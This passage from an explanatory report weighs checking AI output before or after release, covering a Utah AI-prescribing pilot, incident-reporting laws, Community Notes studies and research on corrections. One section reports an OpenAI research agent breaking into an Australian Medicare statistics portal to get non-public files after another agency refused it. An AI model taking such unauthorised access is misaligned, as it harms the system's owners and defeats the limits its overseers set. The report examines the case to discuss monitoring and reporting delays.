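*H* is the total harm to everyone who sees the output. A false news alert that costs each of a million readers a tenth of a cent also does $1,000 of harm. One editor can check the alert for all of them, but they all have to wait.

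Errors that do equal harm at first can have different values of *k*. Wrongly refusing a loan and wrongly paying a stranger might each cost $1,000, but the bank can reconsider the loan next week, while the stranger may have spent the money. For a published claim, *k* depends on how many readers the correction reaches and how far it changes their minds. *k* is 1 if nobody will look at the answer again, as with the chatbot's Isa advice.

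The rule leaves out correct outputs that the checker wrongly blocks. An organisation can add the loss from blocking them to *D*, and for a strict checker that loss may be larger than the loss from the delay itself.

Cheap automatic checks pass this test far more easily than human ones. In the example with a 0.1% error rate, a program that caught only 30% of the errors would still prevent 22.5 cents of harm per output. If it cost a cent to run, it would be worth using on every output, even though a human check would not. Setting the timing by the stakes therefore usually means screening every output automatically and reserving human checks for the dangerous ones.

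The main purpose of sampling after release is to estimate *p*; it does little for people who have already received a wrong answer. In the example, checking before release becomes worthwhile once the error rate passes about 0.9%, and an organisation that never checks what it has released won't know when that happens.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing a version of this policy. On 5 October 2026 the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system assesses adults with mild to moderate acne and prescribes treatment without an office visit. Patients answer a questionnaire, scan their faces from five angles, and receive a plan in 10 to 15 minutes, according to Lund (2026) in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*.

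The timing of the checks changes as the pilot grows:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review each prescription, and both must approve it before it goes to a pharmacy.
- For up to 500 patients after that, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- In the last stage, a physician reviews a monthly sample of at least 10%, plus every case with a reported side effect.

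This schedule comes from the company's announcement and largely matches the one in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third.

To move up a stage, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours, and physicians then return to approving every prescription in advance.

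Utah also limited the harm that a wrong prescription could do. The AI can choose only from low-risk creams and gels, and it must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The state office says it is less willing to test a use of AI the more damage an error could do (*H*) and the harder that damage would be to reverse (*k*).

Starting with full review makes sense because nobody yet knows *p* for real patients. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser says the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but real patients, unlike test cases, can stop using the cream or forget to mention a pregnancy. Full review is expensive, though, and the $4.99 a month that patients pay could hardly cover two physicians reading every prescription indefinitely.

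### What a clean record can show

A staged pilot is good at finding common errors but can miss rare ones. If the AI chose the wrong cream for one patient in ten, two physicians reading 100 prescriptions would almost certainly notice. But if they found no serious error in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, because at that rate there is roughly a one in twenty chance of seeing no errors in 100 patients. Finding none in 500 patients would lower the limit to about 0.6%.

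Suppose the AI makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in a thousand. There is a 61% chance that it would make no such mistake with 500 patients, in which case the pilot would probably move on to sampling. If the service later grew to 50,000 patients, the AI would make the mistake with about 50 of them, and a 10% sample would include about five. Reviewers would then have a good chance of finding the problem, but only after many patients had received the wrong treatment. An injured patient might report it sooner, which is why Utah reviews every reported side effect as well as the sample.

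The 95% target measures how often physicians agree with the AI, which is slightly different from safety. It allows five disagreements in 100 cases, which is tolerable if the physicians merely preferred another cream but alarming if the AI prescribed to five pregnant women. The state therefore also requires that the system never miss a mandatory refusal. The agreement rate can be misleadingly high, too, if physicians approve a plan partly because the AI has already proposed it.

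Pooling different cases can hide errors as well. In an older Utah pilot, Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Originally, the whole pilot could move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions, but the state now requires 250 within each group of medicines. The change is sensible because an error-free record made up mostly of blood pressure tablets is weak evidence about a rarely prescribed heart drug.

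In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending that pilot, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Hooper Lundy also notes that the incidents Doctronic had reported carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk to patients. Both sides could be right, since a rare and serious incident could still follow a few months of minor ones.

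### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act also sorts systems by risk. Its high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, lending and policing. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to override or stop the system, and to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without thinking.

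Article 14 mostly leaves open when the person should check the output. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a database, it requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to police, migration or border work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

None of this applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring. Systems built into products such as medical devices have until 2028.

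Other rules set deadlines for telling the authorities after something has gone wrong:

| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days after the provider learns of a serious incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Covers only high-risk systems, so it has little effect before December 2027 |
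| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Utah's clinical pilots | 24 hours for a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure | In force for participating companies |

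The EU also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Act doesn't set a deadline in days.

In the EU, California and New York, the deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the company learns of it. A company that checks late can therefore report late and still meet the deadline.

### The Medicare breach

A case from Australia shows how long it can take for such a clock to start. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, running internally without the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament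 to reconstruct what followed.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review covering billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email.

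The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. A 15-day deadline counted from 12 August would have brought the email forward by two weeks, but only earlier checking could have shortened the weeks before that date.

No such deadline clearly applied. California's law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, while this breach exposed aggregated statistics. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that no individual's medical data was involved, but described the reporting delay as utterly unacceptable. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have responded better.

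The agent took an action rather than making a false claim, but delay matters for a similar reason. Services Australia couldn't fix a weakness it didn't know about, so the portal stayed open to anyone else who found the same way in. Early notice could not have prevented the breach, but it would have lowered *k*.

### When nobody knows the stakes

The Medicare case also illustrates a difficulty with setting the timing by the stakes, which often become clear only after the error. Research into medical spending sounds harmless, so a manager sorting tasks by topic would probably have let it run unchecked.

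One reply is to use the average harm, which includes rare disasters, rather than the typical harm. Suppose an error in a research task usually costs $20, but one error in a thousand costs $1 million. The average is about $1,020. With the other figures from the first example, a check would be worth about 14 cents based on the typical harm and almost $7 based on the average. This calculation is correct, but it requires knowing how often the disasters happen, which even 500 clean cases can't establish.

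A more practical reply is to sort by what a system can do rather than by the task it is given. An agent might read public web pages freely but need approval before sending commands to someone else's server. The OpenAI agent's failed attempt on the first agency was a warning sign, and an automatic monitor that paused the run there could have prevented the breach without anyone predicting that medical statistics would be dangerous. Utah's mandatory refusals work similarly, by handing a case to a physician when it turns out to be riskier than it looked. Both safeguards depend on someone having foreseen the kind of danger.

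Who estimates the stakes also matters, because the company has a reason to guess low. It pays for the review and loses customers who dislike waiting, while much of the harm falls on other people. Utah lets companies propose their own safety targets, but the state office and the licensing regulator must approve them before the pilot starts. For most chatbots and agents, the company alone decides which outputs are risky enough to check before release.

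## How much of a claim's spread a correction can still prevent

A company that releases AI output first and corrects it later is betting that most of a claim's audience has yet to see it when the correction arrives. Researchers can test this on X by comparing how a post spread before and after its Community Note became visible, since the public data include that time. The posts come from people rather than chatbots, but a late correction is limited in much the same way, because it can only prevent spread that hasn't happened yet.

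### What happens after a note appears

Slaughter and colleagues (revised March 2026) followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023. Contributors had proposed a note on each post, and 6,757 posts eventually displayed one. The researchers tracked reposts, likes, replies and views over time, so they knew how fast each post was spreading when its note appeared.

It is harder to know how the post would have grown without the note. Most posts spread more slowly as they age, so a slowdown after the note is weak evidence that the note caused it. Slaughter and colleagues therefore compared each noted post with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of posts without notes that had grown in the same way until the note appeared. Suppose a post had 100 reposts after two hours and 400 after eight, when its note appeared. If no other post matches that history, 70% of one post's count plus 30% of another's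 might. If the mix then gains 200 reposts and the noted post gains only 110, the note prevented an estimated 90 reposts. The estimate would be wrong if something else slowed the noted post at the same moment, such as a television report debunking the claim.

After a note appeared, further reposts fell by an average of 46.1% and further views by 13.5%. Measured over the posts' whole life, the reductions were only 11.6% for reposts and 5.5% for views.

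### The share still to come

The two sets of figures differ because a correction can't prevent sharing that has already happened:

total reduction = reduction in later growth × share of growth still to come

If a post would have had 1,000 reposts without a note, and 750 of them come before the note, only 250 are left to prevent. The note prevents 46.1% of those, or about 115, which is 11.5% of the total.

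The formula can also be used to estimate how much of a post's spread was still to come when its note appeared. For reposts the share is 11.6 / 46.1, or about 25%. For views it is 5.5 / 13.5, or about 41%. The share is probably higher for views because people go on seeing a post after others have stopped sharing it. Both figures are rough, since averages over thousands of posts don't multiply exactly.

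The formula gives the largest share of reposts that any correction could have prevented at that point. If X had deleted all these posts instead of adding notes, it would have prevented only about 25% of the reposts. Better wording could at most have roughly doubled the notes' effect, and only adding them earlier could have increased it further.

Slaughter and colleagues also split the posts by how quickly the note arrived. The last column below applies the formula to their results, assuming that a note cuts later reposts by 46.1% no matter when it arrives.

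| Time from post to note | Fall in total reposts | Implied share of reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 24.9% | 54% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 12.3% | 27% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 4.3% | 9% |
| 47 hours or more | 0.1% | Under 1% |

Notes that arrived on the first morning had an effect of 24.9%, compared with 4.3% for those that arrived on the second day. This is only an association, because posts that get quick notes differ from those that get slow ones. Raters probably agree sooner about a plain falsehood than about a half-truth, and a plain falsehood may also lose more of its sharers once it has a note. If so, part of the gap would remain even if all notes arrived equally quickly, and moving a note from the second day to the first morning would not raise its effect by the full difference.

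### Other estimates from X

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) used a larger collection of 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. It matched each noted post with a similar post that had no visible note and compared how much reposting slowed for each. For example, if the noted post drops from 100 reposts an hour to 20 while its match drops from 100 to 50, the note has cut reposts by 60%.

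Reposts fell by an estimated 61.2% over the 12 hours after the note appeared. The reduction grew from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% by the twelfth, perhaps because each prevented repost also prevents the reposts that would have followed from it. Over the first 36 hours after posting, however, total reposts fell by only 14.9%.

*Collaboratively Adding Context to Social Media Posts* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024) compared posts whose notes barely passed X's threshold for display with posts whose notes barely missed it. This makes the two groups more alike, but it leaves only 575 posts with displayed notes and 711 without.

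| Study | Fall in later reposts | Fall in total reposts | Implied share still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slaughter and colleagues | 46.1% | 11.6% | 25% |
| Renault and colleagues | 49.1% | 16.3% | 33% |
| Chuai and colleagues | 61.2% | 14.9% | 24% |

Renault's share is higher because popular posts got their notes sooner. The average note took about 15 hours, by which time a post typically had almost 80% of its reposts, and that delay alone would suggest a total reduction of about 10%. The same thing seems to have happened in the larger collection, where noted posts averaged 1,792 reposts instead of a predicted 2,222. Total reposts therefore fell by 19%, although the average reduction per post was only 14.9%.

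The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Renault and both coauthors also worked on the 2026 paper. Slaughter's team provides the more independent check. X ran its own experiment in 2021 and found 25% to 34% fewer reposts on posts with a note, but Renault and colleagues advise caution because outsiders can't examine the data.

All these totals describe posts that received a visible note. Chuai and colleagues call their 14.9% reduction a system-wide effect, but only 36,082 of their 237,180 posts, about 15%, had a visible note. Across all posts with a proposed note, the reduction was probably a few per cent at most, though some of those posts were not misleading.

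### Why an earlier study found no effect

Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found no evidence that the programme had reduced reposts or likes. Three of the four authors later wrote the 2026 paper with the 61.2% estimate, so the two findings don't reflect a dispute between opposing groups of researchers.

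The earlier study had only final counts for each post, with no history of its growth. It compared posts from before and after October 2022, when X began showing notes to everyone in the US. Reposts of misleading posts with helpful notes fell by 35.5% relative to misleading posts without them, but reposts of posts that contributors had judged not misleading, and which carried no visible note, fell by 39.5% on the same comparison. Something else on the platform had apparently changed, so the study rightly did not attribute the drop to the notes.

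Final repost counts are a poor measure of this effect because they combine the reposts a note could have prevented with the larger number that came before it. The effect on later reposts was also weaker at first. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the large study, put it at about 25% in each of the first two months, rising to 70.5% by the 21st. If a quarter of reposts were still to come when the note appeared, a 25% cut in those would have lowered the total by about 6%.

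The roll-out study could not have detected a change as small as 6%. When it compared noted posts with truthful ones, the standard errors were consistent with anything from a 41% fall in reposts to a 17% rise. A separate test, which compared posts on either side of the display threshold, was consistent with anything from an 8% fall to a 48% rise. The threshold test does rule out a fall as large as 11.6% in the programme's first half-year, so the later estimates shouldn't be applied to that period.

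Renault and colleagues explain the disagreement in much the same way. A note can halve the sharing of a post from the moment the note appears, but a programme of such notes barely changes the final counts.

### What faster notes could do

Chuai and colleagues simulated every note appearing two hours after its post. Total reposts would have fallen by 52.3% instead of 14.9%. Notes added when a post was more than 24 hours old made no statistically clear difference to total reposts.

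This is the best evidence for the view that fast correction is enough, but the simulation assumes that very early notes would work as well as later ones. Hardly any real notes are that fast. The quickest in the data took an hour and a quarter, and only 5.2% appeared within four hours. Very early notes might work better, since the 2024 version found that notes appearing after four to eight hours cut later reposts by 68.0%, against 46.1% for those that took 20 to 24 hours. But a note written in the first two hours of a breaking story may also be wrong, or too uncertain to persuade anyone.

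Human raters also delay notes, taking about six hours to approve one even when AI drafts it within minutes. Posts in this study received half of their first 36 hours' reposts in the first 6.25 hours. If AI drafted notes instantly but raters took their usual time, about half the reposts would therefore come after the note appeared. Cutting those by 61.2% would lower the total by about 31%, twice the reduction notes achieve now.

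Views are harder to prevent than reposts. If a note cuts later views by 13.5%, one that appeared at the same time as the post would probably cut total views by only somewhat more than that, because stopping early reposts also stops the views they would have brought. X doesn't demote posts that have notes, so the reduction depends on users deciding not to share them. A platform that also demotes the post can do more. According to Chuai and colleagues, Meta has claimed that labelling false content and showing it to fewer people cut later sharing by about 80%, though outsiders can't easily check that figure.

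Notes also lead some authors to delete their posts. Chuai and colleagues found that the odds of deletion were 94.3% higher when a note was visible. A study described by the University of Rochester gives a smaller estimate: authors were 32% more likely to delete posts with public notes than posts whose notes only contributors could see. Deletion stops further views of the post but also removes the note, so someone who saw the claim and returns later will find neither the post nor the note.

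*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared users whose posts received a visible note with users whose similar posts had proposed notes that stayed hidden. The corrected users did not post detectably less misleading material afterwards, so correcting one post doesn't seem to prevent later misleading ones.

### Readers who have already seen the claim

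So far this has been about preventing new exposure. People who saw the post before the note are a separate problem.

Based on figures from Slaughter and colleagues, roughly 593 of every 1,000 views that a post would have had without a note come before the note appears. The note prevents about 55 of the rest, and the other 352 occur with the note displayed under the post. The fall in views therefore understates the note's effect, because many more people see the claim with its correction than avoid seeing it.

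These numbers also help to estimate *k*, the share of an error's harm that remains after a later correction. Suppose every view does equal harm and no early viewer sees the note. If reading the note undid all the harm, *k* would still be 0.59. If it undid half, *k* would be about 0.77. The harm from a reposted claim also varies over time, and in an emergency the early views may matter most, which would raise *k*.

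According to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026), X notifies people who liked, reposted or replied to a post that later receives a note, but only after the note has been visible for 24 hours. The wait presumably avoids alerting people to notes that raters then vote down. Since the median note takes 18 hours to appear, someone who reposted a false claim immediately would typically be notified about 42 hours later.

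Most viewers never learn of a correction, because notifications go only to people who liked, reposted or replied to the post. Renault and colleagues reproduce a January 2024 post that described a cargo ship seized by Yemen's Houthis as Israeli, with a note explaining that the ship was British-owned and Japanese-operated. The post had 623,600 views and about 9,600 likes, reposts and replies. Even if each of those came from a different person, notifications could have gone to fewer than two people for every 100 views. Some people view a post more than once, so the share of viewers notified would be somewhat higher, but most would still not be notified.

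In July 2026 Elon Musk announced that X would send a chat message to people who had interacted with a post before it was corrected. X has notified such users since 2023, according to Social Media Today. A chat message may be harder to ignore, but it would not reach those who only read the post. Meta began testing similar notifications on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in September 2025 (Perez, 2025, *Meta adds new features to Community Notes fact checks*).

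A correction published somewhere else is even less likely to reach people. Chuai and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which more than half of US adults had never visited a fact-checking website. Those people could not have read a correction there, however quickly the fact-checkers published it.

To find out how many people who saw a false claim later saw its correction, researchers have to follow the same people and record whether they saw both. Writers often rely on other evidence when they say that corrections struggle to reach the original audience. Mitchell (2026), in *X Will DM You When Posts You Engaged With Get Fact-Checked*, supports this point with a finding that false news spreads about six times faster than accurate news. That finding doesn't measure the reach of corrections, because accurate news is not the same thing as a correction. A true story about a new railway line, for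 example, doesn't correct a false one about a poisoned reservoir. Relative speed also hardly applies to a Community Note, which goes wherever the post goes once the note is visible.

### Correcting a chatbot's answers

The formula applies directly when an AI system publishes one text to a large audience, such as an article or a public reply from Grok. The publisher can do more than the writer of a note, because it can edit or withdraw the text, preventing all further exposure on its own pages. It can't undo earlier exposure, and copies elsewhere may keep spreading.

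A private chatbot answer has only one reader, so correcting it after that person has seen it prevents no further exposure, but other people may ask the same question. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong voter registration deadline, and 10,000 people would ask about it in the six weeks before the real one. If the provider fixes the error when 3,000 have asked, the other 7,000 won't see it. Correcting a post on X lacks this advantage, because it doesn't seem to change what the author posts next.

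The first 3,000 users still have the wrong date. The provider could message each of them, and it is much better placed to do so than X is to reach people who scrolled past a post. Each user typed a question, and the provider may have a record of it and the answer. Sending the message would probably be the easy part, since Apple told users that its news summaries were unavailable.

Finding the right people would be more difficult. The chatbot will have phrased the wrong deadline in many ways, and told some users the correct date. The provider would need a program to search stored conversations for the error, and the program would make mistakes. If it missed 10% of the wrong answers, 300 people would get no correction. If it also flagged some right answers, the provider would be telling people to distrust a correct date. In those cases, a message with the correct deadline and a link to the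 election office would do less damage than one saying only that an earlier answer may have been wrong.

The provider can't reach some users, because they asked without an account or deleted the conversation and the provider kept no copy. Others will have passed the date on to relatives the provider doesn't know about. Somebody also has to find the error while most of those 3,000 people still have time to register.

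## How much a correction changes the minds of people who read it

Someone who reads a correction may still believe the claim, or may stop believing it but still reason as if it were true. This affects *k*, the share of an error's harm that remains after a correction. The estimate of 0.77 for a typical post with a Community Note assumed that reading the note undid half the harm. Psychologists have measured the effects of corrections for decades, mostly using invented news stories and social media headlines rather than AI output.

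### Why a false claim keeps its influence

*Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes a classic experiment in which people read a report about a warehouse fire. The report first attributed the fire to carelessly stored materials, then withdrew this explanation. Readers acknowledged the withdrawal but still relied on the original explanation when they answered questions about the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect and have two main explanations for it.

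According to the *model-updating account*, readers build a mental picture of what happened, and the false claim often supplies the cause. Removing the claim leaves the event without a cause, so readers revise the picture only partly. According to the *retrieval-failure account*, readers store both the claim and the correction in memory. The claim comes to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort, and the correction fades first. Both accounts could be true, as Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) point out in *The continued influence effect and situation models*.

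The two explanations have different implications for timing. If the hole is the problem, a correction should come before the reader has relied much on the claim, and a warning before the claim should work best. If fading is the problem, a correction should work well at first and then wear off, so a late correction just before a decision could do more good than a prompt one a month earlier.

There is evidence that a correction works better when it gives an alternative explanation to replace the false one. In *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, people who read a vague correction with no alternative referred to the false information as often as people who read no correction. An explicit correction lowered the average score for such references by 2.5 points with an alternative and by 1.9 points without one, so most of the reduction seems to come from saying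 clearly that the claim is false.

Hey and colleagues tested the model-updating account more directly. Their 435 participants read that a waterworks had closed because a company dumped toxic chemicals, and then read a retraction. The statements came from credible journalists or less credible bloggers, and participants learned which either just before each statement or only after it. Credibility changed the claim's continued influence only when people knew it in advance, even though those who learned it afterwards also had the information when they answered the questions. If AI output works the same way, a note at the end of an article saying that AI wrote it comes too late to change how people read it.

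Forgetting can't be the whole explanation. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* notes that people sometimes use a false claim even when they demonstrably remember its correction. But the experiments on the order of display fit the memory account better.

### Before, with or after the claim

*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,683 people in total. Participants rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. Depending on their group, they saw a "true" or "false" tag just before, with or just after each headline, or no tags at all. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

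| When the tag appeared | Misclassified headlines a week later, compared with no tags | Change in rated accuracy of false headlines (scale of 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the headline | 25.3% fewer | −0.12 |
| With the headline | 8.6% fewer | −0.08 |
| Just before the headline | 6.6% more in the first experiment, 5.7% fewer in the second | +0.04 (not significant) |

Brashier and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is remembering the correction. A tag after the headline gives readers feedback on a judgement they have just made, and people remember feedback well. If the problem were resistance to revising beliefs, a tag before the headline should have worked best, because readers would have had no belief to revise.

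The 25.3% figure combines true and false headlines, and much of the advantage came from the true ones, which people believed more readily a week after seeing a "true" tag. For false headlines alone, showing the tag after the headline was not significantly different from showing it with the headline (P = 0.154). The experiments are therefore good evidence against showing a correction before a false claim, but only weak evidence for showing it after the claim rather than beside it.

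Nadarevic and Fazio ran a conceptual replication, reported in *The timing of fact-checking feedback and its consequences for underlying memory processes*, in which people saw statements about products with a tag giving a verdict before or after each one. People remembered the tags and the statements better when the tags came after. Perhaps they paid less attention to a statement once they had seen the verdict, or failed to connect the two. The test measured memory rather than belief, and remembering a false statement better is not obviously an advantage.

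These results don't count against checking before release, because everyone read the false headlines, whereas an editor who deletes a false sentence keeps readers from seeing it. Everyone who saw a "false" tag also saw it within seconds of the headline, so the correction delay was close to zero in every group. Brashier and colleagues say that not seeing misinformation would be ideal, since even one exposure makes a fake headline seem truer. Van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, add that repetition increases belief most during the first few exposures.

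The finding applies when a false statement will appear anyway, as when a chatbot's provider discovers a mistake in an answer that the user has already read. Even then, the experiments may exaggerate the benefit, because participants rated every headline. People scrolling through a feed or skimming an answer may not form a clear judgement for the correction to change.

### When the correction comes days later

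Few experiments have varied the correction delay. In *The effect of correction timing on the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Jia, 2024), 86 students read short stories containing a false claim, which was corrected immediately, after a day or after a week. When the correction offered another explanation, students who had waited a week relied more on the false claim in their inferences than the other two groups. When the correction came from an authoritative source instead, the one-week group relied on the claim more than the one-day group, but not detectably more than the group corrected immediately. When asked directly about their beliefs, the groups mostly did not differ.

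These results are fragile because each group had only 25 to 31 students. Jia also cites two earlier studies that found no significant difference between correcting a claim after ten minutes and after two days. So a delay of a day or two may not make a correction much less persuasive to people who read it. If so, the roughly 15 hours that a Community Note typically takes would do harm mostly because some people never see the note and others act on the claim before it arrives.

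### A misleading article written by AI

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to AI errors in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. They had ChatGPT write misleading articles in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone, and edited the text to make it clearer and more like deliberate misinformation. After reading an article, participants rated statements about the theory to measure how much the article had influenced their reasoning. A control group read something harmless.

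The first experiment, with 603 people, tested general warnings. One group read a passage before the article explaining that AI systems can be biased and make things up. Another saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The passage lowered people's trust in AI-generated information, but neither warning significantly reduced the article's influence.

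The second experiment had 620 participants and used a new article that included invented experts and statistics. One group read a longer general warning before the article, another read a 77-word correction after it, and a third read both. The correction said that fact-checking had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory.

Spearing and colleagues report the effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The correction reduced the article's influence by a modest 0.36. The warning reduced it by 0.25, which was not statistically significant. The correction and the warning did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't prove that corrections work better than warnings. Combining them worked better than either alone and was the only treatment that left no detectable influence. With about 100 people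 in each group, the experiment could have missed a small remaining influence.

A reader who knows that AI systems invent statistics still can't tell which statistics are invented. The correction gave readers some of that information, and the warning may have made them more willing to accept it. The standard disclaimer did neither. This is another reason for providers to name the error when they message users about a wrong answer.

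The experiments provide limited evidence about timing for two reasons. Readers saw the correction immediately after the article and answered the questions about a minute later. The experiments also measured agreement with an economic theory, which people can believe for reasons unrelated to the article. A plain factual error, such as a wrong date, may be easier to correct.

### How long the effect lasts

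In *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, Chae, Groeling and Song (2026) followed 6,983 people in two experiments. In the first, participants read fact-checks of claims about US politicians, then rated their belief in the claims immediately and again two weeks later. The fact-checks changed beliefs at first, but most of the effect was gone after two weeks.

The second experiment used two misleading claims, one about Donald Trump's plans for the US Medicare programme and one about Kamala Harris's position on police funding. Some participants later received reminders to consider whether the claims were accurate, but did not see the full fact-check again. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned*, the fact-checks' effect weakened after about five to seven days, while people who got reminders were more likely to retain the correction for up to two weeks.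 Yonsei University's *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026) suggests that people no longer had the correction in mind when they needed it, though they had not necessarily forgotten it.

Eight panel studies during the 2020 US election, with 17,629 participants, originally seemed to show that 66% of a fact-check's effect remained after a week and 50% after more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* lowers these figures to 48.9% and 34.3%, and the second is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Results varied widely between corrections, and one of the six followed for more than two weeks kept almost all of its effect.

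A correction can lose its effect without people returning to the false belief, because the claim's effect fades too. In the second experiment of *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, about 300 people answered questions immediately and about 300 after a delay. On an effect-size scale from 0 to 1, the claim's effect was 0.43 in the immediate group and 0.15 in the delayed group, while the correction's effect was 0.49 and 0.07, respectively. The correction faded more than the claim, as the retrieval-failure account predicts, but the claim's weaker effect also left less to correct.

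The fading of a correction's effect matters most when people act on a belief much later. A voter who learns the right registration deadline and registers that evening doesn't need to remember it. But suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a gardener in January that a weedkiller is safe for ponds, and corrects itself the next day. If the gardener doesn't buy any until April, a reminder then might help more than getting the January correction a few hours sooner.

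### Conclusions that outlast the claim

People also draw conclusions from a false claim, and a correction may leave these in place. In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) had people read a news article about a fictional fraud, and some then read a correction. Across two experiments with 263 and 429 participants, the correction weakened belief in the fraud more than it weakened the conclusions people had drawn from it about the accused person's character. This is partly reasonable, because learning that somebody did not commit one fraud doesn't prove that they are honest, although it removes the reason for thinking otherwise.

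Van Huijstee's dissertation, *As a matter of fact, facts don't always matter*, concludes that studies measuring only belief in a claim have probably overestimated how well corrections work. Correcting a claim quickly may not stop it from affecting attitudes. Thorson's *Belief Echoes* (2016) found in three experiments that negative political claims still did so even when corrected immediately.

Other evidence is less discouraging. *Did he or didn't he?* describes the research on impressions of people as mixed, possibly because a retracted claim keeps its influence only when it fits what else readers know about the person. Chae and colleagues found no durable belief echoes over two weeks, so such effects may be real but short-lived. In the 2020 election experiments, the false claims lowered feelings towards the people targeted by an average of 0.74 of a point, and the fact-checks raised them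 by 0.80. Both estimates are imprecise, but they suggest the corrections undid most of a very small effect.

How much a correction to AI output changes a user's mind probably depends largely on the kind of error. If a chatbot gives the wrong opening time for a museum, the user can replace it with the right time and has little else to revise. If it says that customers have sued a local builder, and later withdraws this, the user may still feel that the builder is unreliable and hire somebody else. A company that measured only whether users remembered the correction would count both corrections as successes.

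### Why the reviews disagree

A *meta-analysis* averages the results of many studies. In 2023, Chan and Albarracin published one on misinformation about science that became known for finding that corrections don't work. They reported an average effect of *d* = 0.19, which was not statistically significant, and lowered it to 0.11 after fixing some coding errors. An earlier meta-analysis on misinformation in general had found effects of 1.14 to 1.33.

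*Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) argues that the meta-analysis's null result came from averaging two different comparisons. Suppose people rate a false claim about a sweetener at 30 out of 100 if they have never read about it, 70 after reading an article that makes the claim, and 50 after reading a correction. The correction lowered belief by 20 points, but belief is still 20 points higher than if people had never read about the claim. The meta-analysis counted the first difference as positive and the second as negative, so the two would average zero even though the correction undid half of the article's effect. *Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025) compares this to concluding that a diet failed because someone who wanted to lose ten pounds lost only five.

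In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) say they never suggested that corrections had no effect. A zero in their analysis meant that correction and persistence were equally strong. They combined the two partly because only 28% of the experiments measured both, and their main aim was to find out what makes corrections more or less successful. The effect of correction alone was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50).

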